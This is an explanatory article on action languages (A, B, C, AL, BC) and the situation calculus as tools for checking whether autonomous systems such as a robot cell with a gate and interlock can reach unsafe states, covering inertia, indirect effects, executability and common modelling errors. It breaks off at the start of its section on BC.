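# Action languages and the situation calculus for checking whether autonomous systems can reach unsafe states

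## Unsafe states, actions and the problem of describing change

Action languages are small formal languages for stating which facts an action changes, when an agent can carry it out, and which facts depend on which others. The situation calculus is an older formalism for the same purpose, written in classical logic. Researchers in artificial intelligence devised both mainly so that a program could work out the consequences of its actions before taking them. The same descriptions also help to check whether any possible sequence of a machine's actions and outside events can bring it into a state that must never occur.

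Suppose a robot arm works in a fenced cell. People enter through a gate, which they can open and close, and a controller starts and stops the arm. The designers want to ensure that the gate is never open while the arm is running. Each day begins with the gate closed and the arm stopped, and the controller can start the arm only when the gate is closed. The system can still reach the unsafe state in two steps if the controller starts the arm and someone then opens the gate. If the designers add a lock that holds the gate shut while the arm runs, no sequence of steps leads to that state, as long as the lock works.

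### States, actions and reachability

A fluent is a property of the world whose value can change, such as "the gate is open". A state gives every fluent a value, in a combination that the laws of the domain allow. The cell has two yes-or-no fluents and four states, few enough to check by hand. But each additional fluent can double the number of states, and with twenty fluents there may be more than a million. Baral and Son (2007), in *Languages and Theories for Systematically Designing and Analyzing Autonomous Agents*, note that this growth immediately ruled out storing the result of every action in every state. Instead, people write an action description, a set of general statements about the actions from which those results follow.

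Mathematically, that table is a transition system. Gelfond and Lifschitz define it in *Action Languages* as a set S of states, a function V that gives the value V(P, s) of each fluent P in each state s, and a set R of triples ⟨s, A, s′⟩. A triple belongs to R when executing action A in state s can lead to state s′. One can draw the system as a graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows are labelled with actions. An action is executable in a state if at least one arrow with its label leaves that state, and deterministic there if at most one does. An executability condition, like the rule about starting the arm, states when an action can or cannot be carried out. If an action has several possible results, a safety check has to follow all of them.

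A history is a path s₀, A₁, s₁, …, Aₙ, sₙ through this graph, where every step is a triple in R. A state is reachable if some history leads to it from an allowed initial state. A state is unsafe if it satisfies a condition that the designers have declared must never hold. Checking whether the machine can reach an unsafe state therefore means checking whether any path in the graph leads from an allowed initial state to an unsafe one.

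The arrows must include exogenous actions, which are events the system does not choose, such as a component failure or a visitor opening the gate. If the description of the cell lists only the controller's actions, the gate never opens in the model, and the cell looks safe even without a lock.

The requirement that the gate never be open while the arm runs is a safety property. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe the traditional aim of formal verification as showing that "bad things never happen and good things eventually happen". Properties of the "eventually" kind are liveness properties. One of their examples concerns a pair of rescue robots. Once the searching robot reports a trapped person, the lifting robot should eventually come to believe that the person is free. A finite history that ends with the gate open and the arm running refutes the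 safety property, but no finite history refutes a liveness property in this way, because the good thing may still happen later. Designers usually want both kinds of property, since an arm that never starts is safe but does no work.

Safety requires more than a planner normally checks, because a plan can reach its goal after passing through undesirable states. Baral and Son therefore distinguish between asking whether a fluent is true after a sequence of actions and asking whether it is true in every situation along the way. A safety condition must hold throughout every executable sequence, not only the planned one. Some rules also depend on earlier events, such as the rule that an aircraft must not taxi without clearance. Adding a fluent for "clearance given" turns this rule into a condition on single states.

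These methods cover every case that the description allows, including sequences of actions that nobody thought to try. Testing a machine, or a simulation of it, covers only a selection of cases. Training a system on data to behave safely does not give full coverage either, because it produces good behaviour on examples but no explicit account of what each action does, from which the consequences could be derived.

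### Why change is hard to describe

All of this requires a description that specifies the transitions between states correctly. Researchers have worked since the 1960s on three difficulties in writing one.

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, ran into the frame problem while trying to prove the seemingly trivial claim that a person who looks up another's number in the telephone book and dials it will end up in conversation with them. Their seven premises about the book, the telephone and the people were not enough, because they did not guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. Extra hypotheses repaired the proof, but McCarthy and Hayes saw that with n actions and m fluents, they might have to write mn statements that a particular action does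 not change a particular fluent. For ten actions and twenty fluents, that is up to two hundred statements.

Writing them all out solves the purely logical problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, the technique works even for quite complex formalizations. But it is laborious, and an omission is easy to overlook. Suppose the author of the cell's description forgets to state that opening the gate leaves the arm running. Then the hazard, an arm running behind an open gate, no longer follows from the description. It would be better to have a general assumption of inertia, which says that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. Much of the subject's history consists of attempts to state that assumption precisely.

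Inertia alone gives wrong results when actions have indirect effects. If you walk into a room, the direct effect is that you are in the room, but your shirt is now there too. Inertia alone would leave the shirt in the corridor. This example, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the ramification problem, which the encyclopedia traces to work by Finger in 1987. The natural solution is to state once that worn things are where their wearer is, and let that rule override inertia, rather than list each item as a separate effect of walking. In the cell, suppose a switch cuts the arm's power whenever the gate opens. If the description omits that connection, the arm keeps running in the model while the gate is open, which is a false alarm. Omissions can also hide a danger. If restoring power to a conveyor also restarts the arm, and the description omits that connection, the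 graph lacks a real path to the unsafe state.

The qualification problem concerns everything that can prevent an action from working. McCarthy and Hayes returned to their telephone call and listed what might prevent it: the page with the number may be torn out, someone may have inked over the entry, the company may have misprinted it, or the telephone system may be out of order. One can add a condition to exclude each of these, but there is always another obstacle. McCarthy later made the same point about the generalization that turning the ignition key starts a car.

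If a description omits an obstacle to a dangerous action, the worst result is a false alarm, because the description permits something the real machine cannot do. Omitting an obstacle to a protective action is far worse. If a worn relay can keep the stop button from stopping the arm, and the description leaves out the relay, the cell can be proved safe and still injure someone. Modelers can also confuse an action that no one can attempt with an attempt that fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts boarding a plane in London while you are in Sydney with trying to withdraw money that your account does not hold, and finds that the standard formalisms do not distinguish such cases well. A person can still press the stop button when the relay is worn, so treating "stop" as non-executable would delete the arrow for a press that has no effect, and that arrow may be part of a path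 to an unsafe state.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster respond to this by changing what they verify. They argue that no model of the real world is perfect, so one should prove that the decision-making software never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. This guarantee doesn't require a full model of the surroundings, but it leaves the accuracy of the beliefs to a separate analysis. If a gate sensor is stuck on "closed", the software can choose correctly given its beliefs and a visitor can still be injured. An action description can model the sensor and include its failure as an exogenous action. The check then covers the physical outcome too, but only if whoever wrote the description thought of that failure.

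### From situations to answer sets

The formal study of these matters goes back to *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (McCarthy, 1963), a Stanford memo of July 1963. McCarthy wanted a theory for the Advice Taker, a proposed program that would decide what to do by reasoning from stated facts. He defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at some instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so one states facts about it. The memo already uses the word "fluent", which McCarthy borrowed from Newton's term for a quantity that depends on time. In a much-repeated example, a monkey is in a room with a box and some bananas out of reach. From seven admittedly oversimplified statements and some general axioms about causes and abilities, McCarthy derived that the monkey can ultimately get the bananas.

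In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes reworked the theory and added the expression result(p, σ, s) for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s. One can use it to state, for example, that if a person at a safe has a key that fits, the safe is open in the situation that results from using the key. They also sketched ways around the frame problem, two of which remained in use for a long time. One was to declare which fluents an action changes and presume that all the others stay the same. The other relied on rules about what normally happens, though they warned that their ideas about this were "very tentative and may prove useless".

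Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, built the first suggestion into a planning program for robot research at the Stanford Research Institute. Each operator in STRIPS has a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, and facts on neither list remain true. They used a separate mechanism outside logic to update facts, and kept the theorem prover for questions about one world model at a time. They also had to deal with indirect effects. If the program has inferred from the positions of two boxes that the boxes are next to each other, moving one of them should cancel the inference, so they stored with each inferred fact the basic facts that it depends on. STRIPS was efficient, but Baral and Son judge its original notation very restrictive and say its meaning is no longer straightforward after even a slight generalization, such as allowing actions with uncertain results.

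Others wrote rules about what is normal, using nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Inertia then becomes a default that holds unless there is some reason for a change. This looked promising until Hanks and McDermott published the Yale shooting problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* counts among the most troublesome barriers to progress. In the problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a turkey named Fred, who should die. But a logic that only minimizes change also allows an outcome in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, because this replaces one change with another. This matters for safety because, if the target were a person, the harm would not follow from the description, even though the description contains every fact needed to predict it.

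Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, showed that ordinary classical logic can sometimes solve the frame problem after all. Each fluent gets one formula, a successor state axiom, which gives the fluent's value after any action in terms of what held before it. These axioms also imply what does not change, provided they cover every way each fluent can change. The meaning of "situation" has also shifted. It now refers to a history of actions from the initial situation, so two different situations can end in the same state.

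Action languages arose in the early 1990s from frustration with nonmonotonic logic. Baral and Son explain that its finer points were difficult even for specialists, and that encoding loose English sentences in it led to misunderstandings. *Representing Action and Change by Logic Programs* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1993) proposed a language called A, whose statements read almost like English and whose meaning requires only elementary set theory. A is close to a fragment of ADL, Pednault's 1980s extension of STRIPS in which an action's effects can depend on the state. Gelfond and Lifschitz also translated A into logic programs. Because the meaning of A doesn't depend on any logic, one can prove that a translation is faithful to it. *Representing Concurrent Actions in Extended Logic Programming* (Baral and Gelfond, 1993) extended both the language and the translation to simultaneous actions, and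 successors named B and C added indirect effects and other features.

The last thing needed was a practical way to compute with such programs, which answer set programming provided. Lifschitz, in *Two-Valued Logic Programs*, attributes it to work that Marek and Truszczyński, and separately Niemelä, published in 1999, based on a semantics for logic programs from 1991. One writes a problem as a set of rules, and a general-purpose solver computes the solutions, called answer sets. Lifschitz and Turner, in *Representing Transition Systems by Logic Programs*, translated the language C into such rules, so that a solver could reason about actions and make plans directly from an action description. A planner searches for a path to a goal, so it can search for a path to an unsafe state if the unsafe condition is given as the goal.

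## The language A: effects, inertia and executability

Every statement in an action description in A has the same form:

    A causes L if F

In this pattern, A stands for any action, L for a literal (a fluent or its negation) and F for a conjunction of literals. The statement means that carrying out the action in a state where F is true makes L true in the next state. When the effect does not depend on the state, one drops the "if" part. Two fluents are enough for the robot cell, Open for the gate and Running for the arm, and the description takes four lines:

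    openGate causes Open
    closeGate causes ¬Open
    start causes Running
    stop causes ¬Running

A does not distinguish between the controller's actions, start and stop, and the visitors' actions, openGate and closeGate.

None of the four lines mentions what stays the same. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of flipping the switch of one of ten light bulbs. A full table would need 1,024 entries, but A needs only two statements: flipping turns the bulb on if it is off, and off if it is on.

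These statements don't behave like logical implications, although they look like them. In logic, "if p then q" is equivalent to "if not q then not p". Suppose the start button works only when the gate is closed, so that "start causes Running if ¬Open". Reversing this statement in the same way would give "start causes Open if ¬Running", so pressing the button while the arm is stopped would open the gate. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues make the same point about the Yale shooting problem, where the reversed rule would mean that shooting at a living target unloads the gun.

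### From statements to transitions

In A, every assignment of true or false to the fluents is a state. It is convenient to write a state as the set of literals that are true in it, such as {¬Open, Running}. To find where an action A leads from a state s, one first collects the effects that apply there. Gelfond and Lifschitz write E(A, s) for this set. It contains the literal L from every statement "A causes L if F" whose condition F is true in s. A state s′ is then a possible result if

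E(A, s) ⊆ s′ ⊆ E(A, s) ∪ s.

The left half requires every effect to take place. The right half requires everything true in s′ to be either an effect of the action or already true before it.

In the state {¬Open, Running}, the only effect of openGate is Open. The left half leaves two candidates for the next state, {Open, Running} and {Open, ¬Running}. The right half allows only literals that are effects of the action or were already true, which here are Open, ¬Open and Running. This excludes the second candidate, because it contains ¬Running. The arm keeps running because opening the gate does not stop it, which is the assumption of inertia.

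The same definition solves the Yale shooting problem. Waiting has no effects, so E(wait, s) is empty and s′ can contain only literals from s. Each state has exactly one literal per fluent, so s′ must equal s. The gun is therefore still loaded when the shooter fires.

It also follows that every action in A is deterministic, meaning that it has at most one result in each state. If E(A, s) contains exactly one of the two literals for a fluent, that literal fixes the fluent's new value. If it contains neither, the fluent keeps its old value. If it contains both, no state satisfies the condition, because no state makes a fluent both true and false.

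Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues express the same rule as one formula per fluent:

f(t+1) ↔ Γ(f) ∨ (f(t) ∧ ¬Γ(¬f))

Here Γ(f) is the disjunction of all the conditions under which the action makes f true, Γ(¬f) is the disjunction of those under which it makes f false, and both are evaluated at time t. For openGate, the formulas reduce to "Open is true at t+1" and "Running has the same value at t+1 as at t". This is the idea behind Reiter's successor state axioms. But the formula matches the definition only if the effects never conflict. When Γ(f) and Γ(¬f) are both true, the formula makes f true, whereas under the definition the action has no result.

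Actions in A are deterministic, yet a real stop button sometimes fails. Such apparent chance often comes from a missing fluent. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of turning off a computer. The outcome is uncertain to a lay user, but an expert can list the cases in which the computer stays on. Likewise, one can add a fluent Worn, which is true when the relay in the cell is worn, and write "stop causes ¬Running if ¬Worn". Pressing stop is then deterministic, even if nobody knows in advance whether the relay is worn. When no such fluent is available, one needs a more expressive language than A.

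### The four states of the cell

The cell has four states, determined by whether the gate is open or closed and whether the arm is running or stopped. The day begins with the gate closed and the arm stopped, and the unsafe state is the one with the gate open and the arm running. The actions start and stop change only the arm, while openGate and closeGate change only the gate. An action whose effect is already true, such as opening an open gate, leaves the state unchanged.

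Each corner thus has four outgoing arrows, two to its neighbours and two back to itself, for sixteen in all. Two paths lead from the initial state to the unsafe one in two steps: start then openGate, or openGate then start.

STRIPS could describe this cell equally well, but each STRIPS action has only one fixed set of effects. The difference appears if the gate has a single push button, which opens it when it is closed and closes it when it is open. In A, this takes two statements about one action:

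    push causes Open if ¬Open
    push causes ¬Open if Open

In STRIPS, one has to split the button press into two actions with different preconditions. Each additional effect that depends on a different fluent can double the number of actions. ADL and A allow conditional effects for this reason.

Nebel (2011) proved in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* that no compact translation can remove conditional effects if plans may grow only linearly in length. A compact translation exists if longer plans are acceptable.

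### When an action cannot be carried out

So far every action is executable in every state, but the real controller refuses to start the arm when the gate is open. One can express this in A, in a roundabout way, by adding a statement that contradicts an existing one:

    start causes ¬Running if Open

When the gate is open, E(start, s) now contains both Running and ¬Running. No state contains both, so the action has no result there, and the arrow disappears. Gelfond and Lifschitz translate any STRIPS precondition F into A in the same way, by picking a fluent P and adding that the action causes both P and ¬P if F is false.

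The trick works only under their 1998 definition of the language. In the original A of 1993, every action had a result in every state, and a pair of statements that could conflict made the entire description inconsistent. *Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*, by Lobo, Mendez and Taylor, still uses this older style, with a function that gives a next state for every action in every state.

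The 1998 definition makes accidental contradictions more dangerous. Suppose one engineer writes that restoring power restarts the arm, and another writes that restoring power leaves the arm stopped if the gate is open. The 1993 definition makes this description inconsistent, so someone has to find out why, whereas the 1998 definition makes restoring power impossible while the gate is open. If the real arm does restart with the gate open, the graph is missing a path to the unsafe state, and the engineers get no warning.

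Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues note that such a conflict can reflect either a mistake in the description or a state that cannot occur. *Specifying and Reasoning about CPS through the Lens of the NIST CPS* (2022), on computer-controlled physical systems, takes the more cautious view that an action with no resulting state leads to an error. A safety check should at least list these cases so that a person can decide which were intentional.

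Later dialects instead have an explicit statement, "impossible A if F". Balduccini and Gelfond's *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog* uses it to state that one cannot close a switch that is already closed. In *REBA* (2015), a robotics architecture, a similar statement prevents a robot from moving to its current location.

Other dialects list the conditions under which an action is possible. Baral, in *Relating logic programming theories of actions and partial order planning*, added "executable A if F" to the 1993 language, and *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey, also uses this form. If an action has several such statements, Dovier, Formisano and Pontelli (2009), in *Multi-valued Action Languages with Constraints in CLP(FD)*, require at least one of the conditions to be true. They also point out that a statement that an action is impossible can be read as shorthand for a pair of contradictory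 effects. Such a statement therefore adds no expressive power, but it makes the author's intention clear.

Forgetting an "impossible" statement can cause only false alarms, because an action is executable unless some statement rules it out. With "executable", an action that has no statement can never occur, so forgetting the one for openGate hides every path that includes that action, much as leaving the visitors out of the description would. This is a good reason to prefer "impossible" in a description meant for safety checks, though in either style a statement that rules out too much will hide paths.

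One way to rule out too much is to declare an action impossible because it is unwise. Lobo and colleagues describe a robot that has to replace the bulb of a halogen lamp, and burns out its own circuits if the lamp is on at the time. Their description keeps the action possible in both cases and states the damage as an effect:

    changeBulb causes burnOut if switchOn
    changeBulb causes bulbFixed if ¬switchOn

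If the action description had made changeBulb impossible while the lamp is on, no path would lead to a burnt-out robot, but the real robot could still try to change the bulb.

An impossible action is also different from one that has no effect. If visitors can press the start button while the gate is open and the controller ignores the press, the accurate description is "start causes Running if ¬Open". Its graph has a loop where a description that makes start impossible has no arrow, but both descriptions have the same reachable states. If the controller instead stores the command and carries it out later, the press does change the state, and only a description that allows the press can include that change.

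### Locking the gate

Suppose the hardware makes it impossible to start the arm while the gate is open. Adding "impossible start if Open" removes the arrow from the bottom left of the square to the unsafe corner, along with a loop at the unsafe corner. This rules out the path openGate followed by start, but not start followed by openGate, because the rule applies only when the arm starts and a visitor can still open the gate afterward.

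The lock on the gate supplies the missing restriction, so the description now includes

    impossible start if Open
    impossible openGate if Running

The cell can enter the unsafe state only if someone opens the gate while the arm is running or starts the arm while the gate is open, and neither is possible any longer. From the initial state, the cell can reach three of its four states, all of them safe.

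The unsafe state is still in the graph, and closeGate and stop still lead out of it. It is unreachable only because the day begins elsewhere. If a shift could begin with the gate open and the arm running, the two restrictions would do nothing to prevent that. (A static law, which A lacks, could remove the state altogether.)

"Impossible openGate if Running" is also a claim about a piece of metal. Balduccini and Gelfond model faults with a fluent for each component that can break, and with exogenous actions that make it true. In their electrical circuit, a power surge damages a relay, and also a bulb unless the bulb has surge protection. The same method works for the lock. One adds a fluent Broken and an action breakLock, and weakens the restriction on the gate:

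    breakLock causes Broken
    impossible openGate if Running, ¬Broken

Now the cell can reach the unsafe state in three steps: start, breakLock, openGate. Whether the designers should accept that risk depends on how likely the lock is to fail, which A cannot express.

### Asking questions about the graph

The 1993 language mixed descriptions of actions with statements of the form "F after A". Gelfond and Lifschitz later admitted that they had "regrettably, glossed over" an ambiguity in using such statements as facts. "The arm is stopped after stop" could mean that someone pressed the stop button and the arm stopped, or that the arm would stop if someone pressed it. They therefore separated languages such as A, which describe a transition system, from the query languages P, Q and R, which are used to ask questions about it. Each query language has axioms, which state what is known, and queries,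 which may or may not follow from the axioms.

The language P is for predictions. Its axioms have the form "now L", and its queries have the form "necessarily F after A₁, …, Aₖ". Here is a safety question about the cell:

    now ¬Open
    now ¬Running
    necessarily ¬(Open ∧ Running) after start, openGate

The query follows if F is true at the end of every history that satisfies the axioms and consists of exactly those actions. With no restrictions, or only the one on start, there is one such history and it ends in the unsafe state, so the query does not follow. With a working lock, no history consists of start and then openGate, so the query and its opposite, "necessarily (Open ∧ Running) after start, openGate", both follow trivially.

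The same problem arises in other formalisms. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) notes that in its logic for robot programs, any fluent is trivially false after an impossible action, so it restricts its successor state axioms to possible actions. Gelfond and Lifschitz suggest an extension of P that helps here. "Possibly F after A" means that "necessarily ¬F after A" is false, and "executable A" means "possibly True after A". One can then ask directly about the hazard with "possibly (Open ∧ Running) after start, openGate", and the answer is no if the sequence cannot occur. It is wise to check both that a protective action such as stop necessarily works and that it is executable.

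P also handles some ignorance about the present. Suppose the only axiom is "now Running", which leaves open whether the relay is worn. The query "necessarily ¬Running after stop" then does not follow, because in one of the histories the relay is worn from the start.

However, each query in P concerns a single sequence of actions, while safety depends on all possible sequences. With four actions there are 4ᵏ sequences of length k, which is more than a million for ten steps. In practice, a solver searches for a sequence that leads to an unsafe state.

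The language Q is for reasoning about past events. It covers a fixed number of steps, with statements such as "start occurs at t₀" and "Open holds at t₂". Suppose investigators know that the gate was closed and the arm stopped at t₀, and that two steps later the gate was open and the arm was running. If the controller could not start the arm while the gate was open, it follows in Q that the arm started first and someone then opened the gate. Without that restriction, it follows only that both events happened, in an unknown order.

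R adds hypothetical questions about any point in such a history. In the first case, investigators could ask whether "necessarily ¬(Open ∧ Running) after stop, openGate at t₁" follows. It does, which means that the cell would have remained safe if someone had stopped the arm before the visitor opened the gate.

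## Indirect effects, state constraints and simultaneous actions

Suppose the cell has no lock, but a switch cuts the arm's power whenever the gate opens. It is better to describe this interlock once, as a relation between the fluents for the gate and the arm, than as an effect of each action that opens the gate. In A, one could write "openGate causes ¬Running", but the gate may also open because someone pulls an emergency release or a forklift hits it, and each of these actions would need the same line.

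The language B makes this possible with static laws, which have the form "L if F" and mention no action. The interlock becomes

    ¬Running if Open

B also keeps every statement of A, under the name of dynamic laws.

### Working out indirect effects

Gelfond and Lifschitz treat a static law as a rule of inference from the facts in F to L. For any set X of literals, they write Cn(X) for the result of adding the conclusions of static laws to X until there is nothing new to add. With the interlock law, Cn({Open}) is {Open, ¬Running}. Like the statements of A, the law works in one direction only, so Cn({Running}) is just {Running}.

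A state in B is an assignment to the fluents that contains all its consequences. {Open, Running} is not a state because it contains Open but not its consequence ¬Running, so the cell now has three states instead of four.

An action A can lead from a state s to a state s′ if

s′ = Cn(E(A, s) ∪ (s ∩ s′)).

As before, E(A, s) contains the direct effects of the action. The intersection s ∩ s′ contains the literals that are true both before and after, which inertia explains. Cn adds the indirect effects. The state s′ must contain exactly the literals explained in one of these ways. Since s′ appears on both sides, one checks whether a proposed state satisfies the equation. The equation comes from McCain and Turner's *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, and without static laws it reduces to the condition that defines the action language A.

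Suppose a visitor opens the gate while the arm is running. Then s is {¬Open, Running} and the only direct effect is Open. The candidate next state {Open, ¬Running} has no literals in common with s, so the right-hand side is Cn({Open}) = {Open, ¬Running}, and the equation holds. The other two states both contain ¬Open, which contradicts the direct effect. Opening the gate therefore stops the arm, although no dynamic law connects the two.

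Suppose someone tries to start the arm while the gate is open. Then s is {Open, ¬Running} and the direct effect is Running. The only state that contains Running is {¬Open, Running}. It too has nothing in common with s, so the right-hand side is Cn({Running}), which is {Running}. The state also contains ¬Open, but no law makes the gate close, so the equation fails and start has no result. The interlock law therefore implies the executability condition "impossible start if Open", and the author no longer has to write it.

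State constraints have the same double role in the situation calculus. McIlraith (1997) observes in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* that they define indirect effects and also impose further preconditions on actions. For a safety check, modelers should compare the implied preconditions with what the real system allows. If people can press the real start button while the gate is open, the dynamic law should still be "start causes Running if ¬Open".

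Static laws can also give an action several results, which never happens in A. Suppose a backup generator can power only one of two conveyors:

    switchToBackup causes Backup
    ¬Conveyor1 if Backup, Conveyor2
    ¬Conveyor2 if Backup, Conveyor1

If both conveyors are running when the power switches over, one of them stops, but either outcome satisfies the equation.

### Why a list of allowed states is not enough

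Researchers before McCain and Turner often wrote state constraints, which are formulas that are true in every possible state, and let the program work out an action's indirect effects. For example, a constraint might be that Open and Running are never true together. The program would then look for the smallest change that made the action's direct effects true without violating a constraint.

Applied to the cell, this method makes the start button close the gate. If the gate is open and the direct effect of the action is Running, closing the gate is the smallest change that restores the constraint. In an example from McCain and Turner, the constraint that whatever walks is alive means that making a dead creature walk would revive it. In another of their examples, a light is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. When someone flips one switch to turn on the light, the constraint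 also allows an outcome in which the other switch moves and the light stays off.

Their remedy was to replace the constraints with one-directional rules, which B later adopted as static laws. An author then has to decide which way the influence runs. There are four ways to exclude an open gate with a running arm, and each gives the two critical actions different results:

| Static laws | Opening the gate while the arm runs | Starting the arm while the gate is open |
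|---|---|---|
| ¬Running if Open | stops the arm | impossible |
| ¬Open if Running | impossible | closes the gate |
| both of these laws | stops the arm | closes the gate |
| False if Open, Running | impossible | impossible |

(B itself has no False, but one can get the same result from two static laws with the same condition and opposite conclusions.)

All four versions have the same three states, so inspecting the states could not reveal that the author had chosen the wrong version. Only "¬Running if Open" fits a switch that cuts the power. The law "¬Open if Running" would suit a cell with a motor that pulls the gate shut and holds it. McCain and Turner (1997) make the general point in *Causal Theories of Action and Change* that a state constraint rules out certain states as impossible but carries no information about causes.

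### Laws of the domain and requirements

Any of these laws makes the check for the unsafe state trivial. The law removes the state from the graph, so no path can lead to it. The answer would be the same even if one deleted every executability condition or added a button that always starts the arm.

That is reasonable if the switch exists and works. The main modelling risk with static laws is stating a requirement as if it were a fact about the system. If the author wrote "¬Running if Open" because the designers had declared that the gate must never be open while the arm is running, the check assumes what it was meant to establish. A reader cannot tell the two cases apart from the description, because the line is the same in both.

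The copied requirement also makes opening the gate stop the arm in the model, as if a protective device were installed. The factory has no such device, so the arm is still moving when the visitor walks in.

An example that McCain and Turner take from Lin and Reiter shows how natural the confusion is. In an ancient kingdom there are two blocks, and the emperor has decreed that at most one of them may be yellow. The second block is yellow, and someone wants to paint the first. If the decree is a constraint with indirect effects, painting the first block changes the color of the second, which is absurd. McCain and Turner therefore treat it as a constraint that only rules out actions, so that painting the first block is impossible. This agrees with ordinary talk about what a subject of the emperor can do. Yet the paint would stick to the block as well as ever. If the emperor's officials want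 to know whether anyone could break the decree, they need a model in which both blocks can be yellow. (Languages such as the extension of C+ for norms of behaviour that Sergot (2004) presents in *(C+)++* can represent what is forbidden separately from what is impossible.)

A law of the domain should remain true even if nobody cared about safety. It may be part of a definition, such as "idle" meaning "not running", a fact of geometry, such as the arm being in only one place at a time, or a description of a device. A requirement states what the designers want and belongs in the query.

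When the law describes a device, it helps to write down the parts and not only the intended outcome. For the interlock, one could write

    ¬Power if Open
    ¬Running if ¬Power

These two laws still exclude an open gate with a running arm. But each is now a claim about one connection in the machine, which an electrician can inspect, and the safety of the cell follows from them. If the electrician finds that maintenance staff have a bypass key, the author changes the first law to "¬Power if Open, ¬Bypass". This puts the unsafe state back in the graph, where the check can test whether it is reachable. The author can use the same method for an interlock that may fail.

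One can also test for the trap before searching for paths, by asking a solver whether the description has any state in which the unsafe condition is true, ignoring the actions and the initial state. Solvers can easily list the states of a small description. In *Action Language BC*, Lee, Lifschitz and Yang found all 13 arrangements of three blocks by asking for paths of length zero. If no unsafe state exists, the static laws alone have ruled it out, and someone should check each of them against the hardware.

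### AL and C

AL is a close relative of B that includes an explicit statement for executability conditions. As Gelfond and Inclezan (2009) define it in *Yet Another Modular Action Language*, it has dynamic laws, static laws (which they call state constraints) and statements of the form

    impossible a₁, …, aₖ if p

This means the listed actions cannot occur together in a state where p is true. If the list contains only one action, this is the usual "impossible" statement.

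Gelfond and Inclezan also add defined fluents, which are true when one of their defining laws applies and false otherwise. A suitcase with two latches, an example by Lin, shows what this changes. The suitcase springs open when both latches are up:

    Open if Up(L1), Up(L2)

In B, Open is an ordinary fluent, and the description has seven states. If someone opens the suitcase and then pushes a latch down, the suitcase stays open by inertia. If Open is instead a defined fluent, the description has only four states, and pushing the latch down also closes the suitcase. The same choice arises with a warning lamp on the cell. Under the law "Lamp if Running", the lamp would stay lit after the arm stopped if Lamp were an ordinary fluent, but would go out if it were a defined one.

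C starts from a different idea. Gelfond and Inclezan summarize the assumption behind AL as "Things normally stay the same" and the assumption behind C as "Everything true in the world must be caused". The laws of C have two forms:

    caused F if G
    caused F if G after U

F and G are formulas about the state that results from a step. U is a formula about the state before the step and the actions that take place during it. If G and U are true, F has a cause. A step from s to s′ is possible when s′ is the only assignment that satisfies every formula that has a cause.

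In C, then, being true and having a cause are separate matters, and inertia is just another kind of cause. The statement "inertial Running" abbreviates

    caused Running if Running after Running

If the arm is running both before and after a step, its earlier motion counts as the cause of its later motion. In the earlier example, a visitor opens the gate while the arm is running, in a cell without an interlock. For the outcome {Open, Running}, the action causes Open and inertia causes Running. These two facts leave only one possible assignment, so the step is possible. For the outcome {Open, ¬Running}, only Open has a cause, so the arm's state is unexplained and the step is impossible.

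Since inertia is optional, an author can omit it for fluents that change by themselves. Gelfond and Lifschitz mention a paper cup with a hole, which is empty unless someone has just filled it. A spring-loaded gate behaves similarly. To model it, the author writes "default ¬Open", short for "caused ¬Open if ¬Open", and omits inertia for Open. The gate then swings shut at the next step unless someone opens it again.

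This freedom also creates a new way to miss a hazard. Suppose the cell's description omits the declaration that the gate is inertial. If someone presses start and leaves the gate alone, the gate's next position has no cause. No assignment is fully explained, so start on its own becomes impossible in every state, and the two-step paths to the unsafe state disappear from the graph. This mistake is impossible in B because inertia is built in.

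C also handles uncertain outcomes directly. In A, a stop button that sometimes fails needed an extra fluent for the worn relay. In C, one can write

    stop may cause ¬Running

which abbreviates "caused ¬Running if ¬Running after stop". If the arm stops, the button is the cause. If it keeps running, inertia is. Both outcomes are possible, and the description contains no information about their likelihood.

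### Circular laws

The action languages B and C often give the same results. In *The Common Core of Action Languages B and C*, Gelfond and Lifschitz translate B into C by rewriting each law and adding inertia for every fluent, and prove that this preserves all states and transitions if the static laws contain no cycle.

Cycles are easy to create. Suppose an author uses two fluents, Running and Moving, for the same thing, and connects them with "Running if Moving" and "Moving if Running". In B, an arm at rest stays at rest until something starts it. The C version also allows a transition in which the arm starts without any action, because each fluent's being true gives the other a cause. In C, the author should instead write a single law, "caused Running ↔ Moving".

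Babb and Lee (2025), in *Action Language BC+*, found the same behaviour with two linked switches, one of which is always up while the other is down. There should be four transitions from a given position: nobody flips a switch, someone flips the first, someone flips the second, or someone flips both. Under the rules of C+, an extension of C, their program returned a fifth, in which both switches change position although nobody has touched them.

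In these examples, the extra transitions can only cause false alarms in a search for unsafe states. They are more serious if a description uses a circular law to establish that a protective condition holds. Suppose a brake has power if it is connected to a powered relay, and each of two relays has power if the other does. Then, in C, the relays can power each other without a battery, and the brake appears to work. B doesn't allow this, because Cn adds only facts that follow step by step from facts already in the set.

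### C+, BC, BC+ and ALM

Later languages mostly combine the strengths of B and C or make large descriptions easier to write.

C+, which Giunchiglia and four colleagues published in 2004, extends C with fluents that can have more than two values. A single fluent can then give the arm's speed as "stopped", "slow" or "fast", whereas the language A would need several fluents and a way to keep them consistent. C+ also lets actions have attributes, such as the destination of a move.

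BC combines the optional inertia of C+ with the recursive definitions of B. A static law in BC can have two kinds of condition:

    conclusion if premise ifcons justification

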